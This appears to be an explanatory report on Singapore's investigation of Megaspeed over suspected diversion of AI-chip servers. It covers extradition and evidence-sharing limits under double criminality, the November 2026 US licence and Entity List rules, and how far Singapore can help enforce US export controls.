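In February 2026 Singapore police, after consulting the Attorney-General's Chambers, concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Huang had committed any offence related to the possibly inaccurate declarations. They did find that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning, which the authorities can issue instead of prosecuting, and Singapore barred her from returning. The Ministry of Home Affairs said it had dealt with past cases similarly. Police returned her passport on 26 February, and she left the same day.

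MHA described the unanswered requests immediately before it described this decision, which suggests a link between them. But neither MHA nor Prime Minister Wong said that the evidence was insufficient because of the missing information. Wong said that the authorities had been thorough and had released Huang because there was no basis for further prosecution.

American records might still have helped. They might have included a supplier's correspondence with its buyers, as well as requests for repairs or technical support that could show where some of the servers ended up. But prosecutors would have needed to connect Huang personally with a false declaration. If Supermicro is right that Megaspeed was never its customer, its correspondence may have been with other companies and may not mention her.

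The records Commerce requested from Nvidia in May 2025 could have been more useful, because they concerned sales to Megaspeed itself. Neither government has said whether Singapore asked for them. The United States never had some of the evidence. MHA said police also needed records from the places where the servers ended up, but it has not disclosed what those jurisdictions provided.

It is also hard to judge the strength of the American evidence from the lack of US charges. Public Trust Tracker had found no public charges or court filings over Megaspeed by 1 December 2026. DOJ may have too little evidence or may still be gathering it. The joint statement promised action for "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", which leaves open whether there was any.

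New records could still affect the case against the company, since the finding of insufficient evidence applied only to Huang. They would be harder to use against her now because she has left Singapore, and police would need to secure her return before any trial. Police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began in February 2025. According to Wong Pei Ting's report, Singapore is also still talking to the US authorities to establish who ended up using the chips Megaspeed bought and to verify the transaction documents.

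## How far can Singapore help to enforce US rules?

Singapore can give US officials information it already holds, help them visit companies that consent, and prosecute people who lied in Singapore. It has far less power to hand over a suspect or compel evidence when the only offence is a breach of US export controls, because its law generally requires that the conduct also be a crime in Singapore (double criminality). In November 2026 the United States tightened its rules on chips going to Singapore, and the two governments began discussing how US officials could do more of the enforcement themselves.

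### Extradition and the Iran case

Singapore extradites people to the United States under a 1931 treaty between Britain and the United States that stayed in force after Singapore's independence. In *Wong Yuh Lan v Public Prosecutor and other matters* (2012), High Court judge Choo Han Teck examined how the treaty applies to US export rules. The United States sought the extradition of four people in Singapore over two schemes.

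In the first scheme, a Minnesota company sold 6,000 radio-frequency modules to a Singapore firm, Corezing, and shipped them to Singapore in 2007 and 2008. Other Singapore companies then sent them on to Iran. Wong Yuh Lan, a secretary at one of those companies, had told the supplier that they were for "a local customer in Singapore". According to the US allegations, some of the modules were found in improvised bombs in Iraq. In the second scheme, buyers got military antennae out of the United States without the licence that American law requires for "defense articles".

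The US request listed 12 counts, including smuggling and illegal exports to Iran. Singapore's Attorney-General's Chambers argued for extradition on only one count against each person, conspiracy to defraud the United States. It said the same conduct would be conspiracy to cheat under Singapore law. A district judge agreed in February 2012 and ordered all four held for surrender.

Choo released two of them that August, Wong Yuh Lan and Lim Yong Nam, whom the Chambers had pursued only over the modules. He preferred a broad "conduct test", under which a court asks whether the same acts, directed at Singapore, would be criminal there, to a test requiring the American and Singaporean offences to have the same legal elements. The request still failed, because Singapore restricted only certain classes of goods to Iran, in line with United Nations resolutions, and did not ban all trade. Choo thought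 that calling the case one of cheating was "far too broad", because the real complaint was that the defendants had broken US sanctions, and the false declarations were only a means to that end.

He also considered what would have happened if the defendants had lied to the Singapore government in the same way. A lie is cheating only if it causes someone to act differently. Singapore would have let uncontrolled goods leave for Iran as readily as for Thailand, so the lie would not have affected what it did. He wrote that treating the conduct as criminal would amount to "the enforcement of another country's trade policies which differed from ours".

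The other two applicants, Lim Kow Seng and Benson Hia, lost. The Chambers had pursued them over the antennae, and Choo held that getting round a licensing system for controlled goods could amount to cheating. US customs officers had let the antennae go because they did not know what the items were. The two men went to the Court of Appeal, which dismissed their motions in November 2012, and Rajah (2013) gave the court's reasons in July 2013. A later court relied on Choo's account of the treaty when it committed another man for surrender (*In the matter of Chester YANG Yang, Jr*). Parliament has since amended the Extradition Act, so the 2012 judgment is a guide to how a court might reason today but not a full statement of current law.

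### What the case implies for AI chips

AI chips resemble the modules more than the antennae. Whether a chip needs a US licence depends largely on its destination, and Singapore's own control list appears to have no entry for chips controlled only for their AI computing power. If the US made a request accusing someone in Singapore only of sending such chips to China without a licence, a court that followed Choo would probably refuse it.

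An extradition request based on lies to a supplier would have a better chance. The 1931 treaty covers obtaining goods by false pretences, and Singapore is itself prosecuting people for allegedly lying to server suppliers. But in the Iran case, the US also alleged a scheme to hide the real end-user from the supplier, and Choo still focused on the sanctions rather than the lies. A defendant in a chip case could ask a court to do the same. Prosecutors could answer that Singapore now treats lying to a supplier as a serious offence in its own right, whatever happens to the goods afterwards. Neither government has announced an extradition request over the servers, so this argument remains untested.

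Requests for evidence fall under a different law, the Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters Act. A foreign government applies to the Attorney-General, and Singapore courts can then order a bank or company to produce records, or authorise a search. At least for compulsory steps like these, the alleged conduct must also be a crime under Singapore law (double criminality). American investigators who want a Singapore company's bank statements therefore have good reason to allege fraud as well as an export offence. Police and customs agencies can also share information informally, but only what they already have and are free to disclose.

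In the Supermicro case, Singapore was investigating false declarations and related offences. Lying to obtain goods is a crime in both countries, so double criminality does not explain why Singapore got so little help.

### Practical limits

Even where the law allows cooperation, Singapore can often offer little help. Its customs officers see only what traders declare when goods leave the country. *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's statement in November 2026 that the vast majority of advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore never cross its borders. Suppliers ship these chips straight to another country, so customs officers have no declarations for them. The police may find invoices and emails to seize in Singapore, but the servers are not there to inspect.

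Many of the people involved are also abroad, including the six others police are investigating in the Megaspeed case. Singapore can bar them from entering, but it cannot question them unless they come or another country helps.

Visits by US officials also have limits. A company can turn away officers from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), as Megaspeed could have done in June 2025. US prosecutors also allege that people have deceived inspectors during physical checks. Even an inspector who finds every server in its declared place does not know who is using the servers over the internet. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in Singapore or Malaysia without any chip being moved.

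### The US licence rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, the United States released a rule that addresses both the shipments and the rentals. It adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement covers exports from the United States, shipments from other countries and transfers within each of the five. A Singapore company may therefore now need US permission to resell a controlled server to another company within Singapore.

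Chips for companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent company there, are exempt from licensing if the supplier meets reporting requirements. A US cloud company can therefore keep equipping a data centre in Singapore without a licence for each shipment, while a Singapore-owned competitor needs one.

The second part of the rule applies worldwide. It requires a licence for chips that the supplier knows will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that Malaysia also uses in its chip control. That equals 750 chips that score 16,000 each. The rule counts linked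 data centres together, so operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing chips among them. Computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those in online shops, is exempt.

The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres that were already providing more than the threshold to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS is accepting comments until 19 January, so Singapore and its companies can formally ask for changes.

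A licence requirement gives the United States some of the control it lacks after a chip has arrived. BIS can question the buyer before the sale, and a company that hopes for further licences has a strong reason to let inspectors in. Dishonest buyers can still lie on a licence application, as they can on an end-user form, but they would more often be lying directly to the US government. A US case would then be more like the one over the antennae, although a Singapore court would still have to decide whether the conduct was criminal under Singapore law.

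In the rule, the Commerce Department also warns governments that it will monitor "countries that tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the US export-control system. The official summary does not define "tolerate", so an American official could apply the word to Singapore, where a company that breaks the new rule without deceiving anyone commits no offence.

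### Megaspeed on the Entity List

A week later, on 23 November, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed itself and six related firms to its Entity List. Two of the six, Apex Enterprise Solutions and Swiftdata, are in Singapore. The rule lists MSFusion, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International in Malaysia, and Megaspeed (Thailand) in Thailand.

Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the rule's reason for listing the firms, a "significant risk" that they are or will become involved in diverting advanced computing goods to unauthorised users. The rule does not state that any diversion took place. Supplying the seven firms with any item subject to US export regulations, not only AI chips, now requires a licence, and BIS will review applications with a "presumption of denial". Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026) reported that the American and Singaporean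 investigations were both continuing.

BIS could list the companies because a committee of officials from several departments decided they posed a risk. Singapore's prosecutors need evidence of a specific offence by a specific person or company, and they had concluded in February that they did not have enough to charge Alice Huang over the declarations. The listing therefore does not show that Singapore had missed a provable crime. It also does not oblige Singapore to do anything. A local firm that sells Megaspeed an American server risks US penalties but commits no offence in Singapore unless it also breaks a Singapore law.

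### Singapore's offer

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong responded to the chip rule on 17 November, speaking to Singapore media after a summit in Manila. He said the government could facilitate American checks on companies in Singapore if the United States had concerns about how they were using advanced chips. Tham describes the June 2025 visit to Megaspeed as an earlier example. Wong said Singapore could manage any loss of transshipment business and was more concerned about the chips that local companies and data centres use.

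The offer covered servers physically in Singapore, which are the easiest to check and were the part of the trade that Singapore most wanted to protect. On the same day, Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, met Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of BIS. They agreed to follow up on "practical arrangements" for continued access to US technology. Her ministry said the two had acknowledged a strong record of cooperation between their agencies. Less than a week earlier, the Ministry of Home Affairs had complained of limited help from the US Justice Department and the FBI.

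The prime minister went further in Canberra on 24 November, hours after BIS moved to list Megaspeed. He said Singapore did not want companies to use it as "a conduit" around US controls, and was working with the US administration on information sharing and "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement". Wong Pei Ting reported that the prime minister warned this would be complex, because Singapore does not have full information on where the chips end up.

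The phrase fits Singapore's existing policy, because if American officials do the enforcing, Singapore can say it still enforces only its own laws. But the second offer appears to cover chips that pass through Singapore or that companies there merely buy and sell, which are much harder to check than servers in a local data centre. Neither the prime minister nor Teo's ministry mentioned a draft text or a date for completing one.

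Any agreement on US inspections in Singapore would have to specify whether companies can refuse a visit. If they can, the agreement may add little to the checks BIS already makes. Singapore could pass a law requiring companies to admit US inspectors, but it would be using its own powers to enforce American rules. Letting BIS make access a condition of its licences would be easier to reconcile with Singapore's policy, though it would not cover companies that never apply for a licence.

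The governments would also need to agree on which records Singapore could share, and whether US prosecutors could use them in court or only as leads. If Singapore had to compel a company to produce the records, double criminality could become an obstacle again. Singapore also has reason to want firm terms, since it waited more than a year for information about Supermicro. An arrangement that required only Singapore to answer requests would not prevent such delays. Without Malaysia, where many of the servers went next, the two governments would still lack information about part of the route.

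The United Arab Emirates is one example of what a government can get in return. In July 2026, according to *News and Updates* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department approved the UAE government and certain companies to receive advanced chips without individual licences. The two countries had signed an AI cooperation framework 14 months earlier. The UAE had committed to preventing diversion, but it had also promised to match its AI investments with investments in the United States, and BIS cited the UAE's support for an American military operation. Singapore would find parts of that bargain hard to copy because it wants to say the same thing in Beijing as in Washington.

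### Should Singapore do more?

Some of the American criticism of slow action is directed at Washington. The US news outlet Semafor reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had several times put off adding Singapore to the countries that need chip licences, until his department was criticised (Stan, 2026, *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules*). If so, the United States delayed using a power that did not depend on Singapore's help. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the eventual rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

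Singapore has responded to calls to do more by saying that each country must enforce its own laws on its part of the supply chain. Teo told the Semafor event on 16 November that Singapore disapproves of companies breaching foreign laws, but she promised action only against those that "also violate our laws". Her promise did not cover firms that break only US law.

Singapore could close much of that gap by adding AI chips to its list of strategic goods. Malaysia took a similar step in July 2025. Exporting a listed chip without a Singapore permit would then be a crime, even if the exporter made no false statements. Listing the chips would also strengthen US requests for suspects and evidence, because the conduct would more often be an offence in both countries. Choo's judgment treats such a step as a matter for Parliament, not the courts.

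Singapore has good reasons to hesitate before copying an American control into its own list. China could then ask it to copy Chinese controls too. A permit for goods leaving Singapore would also do little about chips that suppliers ship directly elsewhere. Malaysia has its own control but still faces the new US licence requirement on the same terms as Singapore. Singapore would have a stronger reason to adopt a control if the United States offered easier licences in exchange.

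### Access to chips

Licences matter to Singapore because it wants to remain a base for AI companies. Teo calls the goal "trusted access" for legitimate businesses. She has pointed to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as leading AI firms that continue to set up activities in Singapore (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). Those three have American headquarters or parent companies and should qualify for the exemption if their suppliers meet the reporting terms. Singapore-owned data-centre operators and other companies without an American parent have more to lose.

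It was unclear how quickly the rule was affecting them. Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong said on 27 November that the government had not confirmed whether Nvidia had stopped shipping servers with its chips to Singapore.

On 1 December Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised Singapore for cooperating on the new rules and being ready to address American security concerns. He told reporters he wanted Singapore to set an example for other countries' data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026). He also said "trustworthy entities" would continue to get American technology.

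The Commerce Department had classed Singapore as a diversion risk two weeks before Helberg praised it. The two positions are compatible, since a helpful government can still host companies that divert chips. But Helberg works for the State Department, and his remarks did not commit BIS, which decides on licences, or the Justice Department, which controls much of the evidence that Singapore has asked for.
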